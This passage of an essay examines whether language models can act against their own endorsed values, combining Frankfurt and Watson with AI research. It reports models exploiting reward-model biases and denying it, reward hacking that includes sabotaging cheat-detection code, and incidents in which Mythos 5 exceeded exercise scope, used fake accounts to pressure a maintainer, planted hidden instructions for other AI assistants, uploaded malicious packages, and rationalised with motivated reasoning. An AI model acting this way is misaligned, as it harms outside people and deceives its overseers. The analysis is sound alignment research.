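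Han, Chalmers and Izmailov come closest to providing one in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). They trained language models in a maze of emotionally neutral emoji, rewarding some and punishing others, and extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished paths. The punishment direction makes words about failure and impossibility more likely and aligns with negative emotion concepts, although nothing in the maze suggested either. Steering with it produces negative self-reports. The directions have similar effects in models that never saw the maze, so training appears to have attached reward to an existing estimate of how well things are going. This resembles the overlap that Xu and colleagues found between value neurons before and after reinforcement learning. The results don't show whether the maze-trained models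 choose their moves by comparing such estimates.

| Study | What the researchers read | What they changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | Chance of a right answer | Switched off 1% of neurons in one layer | Mathematics accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average; factual recall changed little |
| Xu and colleagues, dopamine neurons | Change in that chance after each paragraph | Added an outside search that picks among four paragraphs | Accuracy of 72.3%, against 66.1% for random picks |
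| Demircan and colleagues | Prediction errors and action values in a game | Switched off one feature in Llama 3 70B | Worse play, less like Q-learning |
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma | Utility of tasks | Added the vector to one task and subtracted it from the other | Share of choices went from about 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma | Utility of tasks | Removed the vector | 98–99% of choices stayed the same |
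| Gilg and colleagues, Qwen | Utility of tasks | Steered along the vector | Share of choices moved by 0.06 at most in the main test |
| Lu, Song and Wang | Good and bad, true and false | Steered along the shared axis | Choices between good and bad changed |
| *Value Entanglement* | Moral, grammatical and economic value | Removed the moral direction | Economic ratings became more accurate |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotion concepts | Intervened on their directions | Generated text changed |
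| Han, Chalmers and Izmailov | Rewarded and punished paths in a maze | Steered along the punishment direction | Negative self-reports |

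## Whether a model can act on a score it does not endorse

Turner describes a man who is kind almost everywhere but has serious problems with anger whenever he enters one particular holiday home with his wife. If he knows this before he enters the house, he will stay away and try to get rid of the anger. The anger controls what he does in the house, but he doesn't endorse it. A score inside a model might work the same way. Steering along the preference vector changed which tasks Gemma chose, but this doesn't show whether anything else in Gemma opposed the change.

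### Three tests of endorsement

Suppose a coding assistant contains a component that rates each draft by how many automatic tests it would pass, and that this rating affects which draft the assistant submits. Developers could test whether the assistant endorses the rating in three ways:

- Stated approval: they ask the assistant whether passing tests is a good way to choose between drafts.
- Retention: they let the assistant decide whether its next round of training should keep the component or remove it.
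- Support from other motives: they give every draft the same rating and see which one the rest of the model favours.

The man's anger fails all three tests. He condemns it, he would take a pill to remove it, and without it his affection for his wife would lead him to behave differently. The results could conflict in other cases. For example, a businesswoman may call her own ambition ugly and still refuse a pill that would remove it.

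The results can also mislead because a model may give whatever answers its trainers liked. It may vote to keep a component it does not endorse because it resists every change to itself or expects the replacement to be worse. Different motives can also favour the same act by coincidence. A kind person's vanity and kindness may both favour a large public donation, though the person might still be ashamed of the vanity.

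### Frankfurt and Watson on acting against oneself

Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire alien to the person it moves. Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). As Sider summarises Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition is a wish that a certain desire be one's will. An unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be his will. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. A "wanton" addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

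This standard is demanding for a model, which would have to represent its own motives and have a preference about which of them determines its behaviour. The courier robot has no such preference, so on Frankfurt's account it neither endorses nor rejects its route scores. The AI that Byrnes imagined, which wants to obey the law but wishes it didn't want to, at least has a desire about its own desires.

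In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. Someone could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to the craving, so it is unclear why these desires should represent what the person really wants. Appealing to a third level only raises the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

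Watson instead separated what people value from what motivates them. When we make decisions, we mostly ask which action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of our desires we want to act on. In one of Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, though she sees nothing good in it. If she gave in, she would act against her values even if she had never thought about her desires.

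Watson's account is easier to apply to a language model, because researchers can ask the model which action is worth taking and compare the answer with what it does. But values in Watson's sense must have some influence on action. A model whose training text includes many essays on why cyberattacks are wrong can write a good one itself. The judgement that cyberattacks are wrong counts as one of the model's values only if it affects what the model does in at least some situations.

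### Whether a model has a standpoint of its own

Someone could object that a model has no point of view from which to endorse anything. On Turner's account, the man's kindness and anger both influence his decisions. If a model is just the sum of such influences, it contains nothing else that could approve or disapprove of them.

Suppose the coding assistant can either cheat on its tests or write honest code, and that its log odds of cheating are a sum:

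log odds of cheating = s + r

Here s is what the component that rates drafts adds to the log odds of cheating, and r is what everything else adds. If s is 2 and r is −1, the log odds are 1 and the assistant cheats 73% of the time. Without the component, it would cheat 27% of the time. The component therefore makes the assistant cheat more often than not, even though the rest of the model makes cheating less likely. But the same sum describes a walker whose love of hills adds 2 to the log odds of going out, and whose dislike of rain subtracts 1. The walker goes out on most wet days, and nobody would conclude from this that the walker doesn't endorse loving hills. According to the objection, "unendorsed" can therefore only mean that other influences outweigh the score, or that the model acts inconsistently from one context to another.

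The man makes plans to stop his anger from controlling him, and neither description captures this. Nothing outweighs his anger in the house, because he acts on it there. He does behave inconsistently, but so does someone who drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, and that person makes no such plans. Nor does the walker plan to stop loving hills. The man can make these plans without a self that stands outside his motives, as long as some of his motives lead him to control other motives.

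The objection still has some force. Suppose that the man, when angry, resolves to spend more time in the house. Each motive now works against the other, and we have no neutral way to decide which of them is really him. We could still say that kindness governs more of his life. Defining endorsement by a model's wider judgements and dispositions is roughly the same move, but it makes endorsement a matter of degree that depends on which situations we count.

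Developers could look for this kind of planning without relying on a model's opinions about itself. They could show the coding assistant a record of how often it cheats when it can see the tests, then let it choose whether to hide them before it starts work. An assistant that hides the tests, but cheats whenever it can see them, resembles the man. If it leaves them visible, its condemnation of cheating may have little effect on what it does.

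### A model trained to deny its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a model whose statements and behaviour disagree. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited the other five, so it seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

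When asked, the model denied having such an objective. The researchers had trained it to deny this, so the denial isn't evidence that any part of the model disapproved of the objective. The experiment shows that a model's reports can differ from its actions, which is easier to produce than a difference between its actions and what it endorses.

Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. One successful method was to look for features in the model's activity, some of which concerned the biases of reward models. These features show that the model had information about the biases, but not that it produced each answer by predicting a score. The model also exploited five biases it had not been trained to exploit, so it probably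 had not just learned 47 separate habits. But a stored fact such as "reward models give chocolate high scores" could still produce the behaviour directly, without any comparison between answers.

### Cheating with permission

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, it reasoned about malicious goals and sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

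The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model cheated just as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

In both cases, the model took similar actions for similar rewards. One explanation is that training a model to do what it regards as wrong makes it more broadly the sort of character that does wrong things. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat and still have a good character, so nothing else needs to change. On this reading, a conflict between a model's habit and its judgement may not last long, because training can bring the judgement into line with the habit.

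A less interesting explanation is that the model learned to associate misbehaviour with the prompt. It would then behave well in ordinary tests but might misbehave again in situations that resembled training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broad misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test an inoculated model with many prompts, including ones that resemble the permission to cheat.

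In both cases, the researchers changed a sentence in the training prompt and measured behaviour afterwards. The comparison shows that the way training presents an action affects what else the model learns from it. It doesn't locate a component that approves or disapproves of cheating.

### An attack that the model called harmful

The best evidence of a model acting against its own stated judgement comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine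 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. It made several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. During the attack, it described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

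In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far, then continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added as many as 16 clarifications, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for 50 turns on a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

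With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack (by preparing it or carrying it out) in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Facts about harm changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an explicit prohibition changed its actions in most samples. If Mythos 5 has a value against harming strangers, that value influenced its actions much less here than an instruction did.

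Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

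### Conflict, inattention and biased belief

Watson's mother would know, while acting, that she saw nothing good in what she was doing, but Mythos 5 may not have made any such judgement while it attacked. Across the models, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of the runs in which they continued the attack. Mythos 5 may have made a judgement only because the researchers asked for one. If so, its attacks look more like inattention than like acting against its values.

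When Mythos 5 did consider the matter, it often found reasons to dismiss its concern. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes Mythos 5 argued that the environment must be artificial because its clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct. All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no access to information about the training, so their evidence is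 indirect.

Anthropic found a similar bias in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The operators had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Other copies of Mythos 5 later judged each result the model had received, without the surrounding context, and considered 79% of them evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

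At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and therefore not acceptable, before concluding that it was probably in a simulation. Here the judgement against the attack occurred in the model's own reasoning, without a question from outside. It may have had some influence, since a model that didn't care about harming real people would have no need to argue that they weren't real. (The argument could also be mere habit, if the model learned in training to provide a respectable reason for whatever it was about to do.)

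To see how much the belief mattered, Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model now acknowledged in its reasoning 88% of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of samples, as before. The model always abandoned its original route to the upload only when Anthropic inserted a line stating that this was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of samples.

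The AISI tests and this experiment both suggest that doubt had little effect on Mythos 5, while an unambiguous statement or a prohibition usually stopped it. This conflict is weaker than the addict's, because the addict takes the drug knowing exactly what it is, whereas Mythos 5 mostly continued when the evidence still allowed the conclusion that nobody would be hurt.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems that it took for part of the exercise. Its beliefs controlled its actions much more directly. It backed down every time the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Its original target had shut down partway through the task. When its instructions offered a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used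 the command in every sample, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. This model clearly did have other motives for stopping. Its main failure was in how it weighed evidence about whether its situation was real.

Mythos 5 does worse on the test of support from other motives. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, more than any other model. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas newer models such as Claude Opus 5, when they held back, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5's reasons give little sign that it wanted to avoid attacking.

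### The missing evaluator

None of this shows that an internal evaluator caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues worked from behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions. They think the motive behind the biased reasoning was probably to complete the assigned task, but a model could be biased towards completing tasks without having a component that scores progress. It might just have learned to continue whatever it was doing.

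One of Anthropic's experiments supports this simpler explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of samples when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. The instruction was the same each time, so its influence faded as the model took more turns. A score for task progress could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to continue the most recent behaviour.

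Researchers could test for a score by finding a direction in the model's activations that tracks progress on the task, then reducing activity along it while the model considers an attack. If progress scores drive the attacks, the model should attack less often. If they also cause the biased reasoning, the model should become more willing to accept that the maintainer is real. To rule out general damage, the researchers would also need to check that the model still pursues legitimate routes competently.

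### How far to trust a model's reports about itself

Stated approval is the easiest of the three tests to run, but it works only if a model can report its own motives. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, such as which flat to rent, using randomly chosen weights for features like quietness and natural light. When asked, the models reported these weights with some accuracy. A model can therefore at least partly describe the criteria it uses, even when its training examples never state them, but this doesn't show that it approves of them.

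In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Claude's reports about its momentary internal states. He added a direction representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In a second experiment, which has more to do with endorsement, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the word's concept to Claude's internal activity before the answer, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So these reports depend on what is happening inside the model, but they can be wrong, because an experimenter can make the model claim a word it never chose.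 If a model disowns an action, this may mean only that the action didn't match its earlier activity.

Reports also change with how someone asks. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in the PyPI incident whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though it had more evidence by then that the internet was real. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

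Mythos 5's answers also varied with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers by default, but in 27% when it was told its reply was a private note that no operator would read. At least some of its answers were therefore not honest reports of a settled belief. The private answers aren't necessarily the true ones, since the model may infer from the promise of privacy that there is something to confess.

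Anthropic also used its tool for translating internal activity into text. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with a translation that described it as real. The translations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic says the evidence only weakly suggests that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Even if the model privately believed the internet was real, that would not show that it disapproved of the attack. To test whether it endorsed the attack, we would also need to know how it evaluated an attack on real people while carrying one out.

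The research model was much more candid than Mythos 5. When the researchers pointed out that it had explained away evidence, it always admitted at least some bias, and did so fully in 60% of answers. But when asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack a real target, and in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

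### Whether the model or a character endorses the score

When a chatbot condemns an attack, the condemnation might reflect the network as a whole or only the character it is playing. For example, the hidden-objective model refused, as the assistant, to reveal that it was exploiting reward models. When the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation instead, it often revealed this. The network contained the information in both cases, but the training to conceal it had applied mainly to the assistant.

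Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single agent underlying all of a model's personas. Each of their probes was biased towards the persona it had been trained on, rather than towards a common set of preferences. If there were such an agent, as is popularly supposed, we could ask what it endorses. Their method might miss preferences that a linear probe can't detect, but for now there is little reason to assume that a language model has a true opinion beneath its characters.

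A model can also behave like a different character without anyone prompting it to. In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may similarly have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the character that answers questions and the character that attacks may have different values, and neither is acting against its own. The man in the holiday home is different because he is the same person in both places, remembers what he did, and makes plans about it. Mythos 5 has no such continuity unless its summary carries the judgement forward.

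Researchers could investigate this with a preference probe like Gilg and colleagues' vector, if they can find one that works in a model like Mythos 5. They would compare the probe's rating of the attack when the model answers questions about it with the rating when the model carries it out. A low rating in the first case and a high one in the second would resemble Gemma's reversal under the evil persona, which suggests two sets of values in one network. If the rating stayed low during the attack, something else would be driving the model to take an action that its own evaluation rated poorly. The researchers could then raise or lower the rating to check whether it influences the model's behaviour in that setting.
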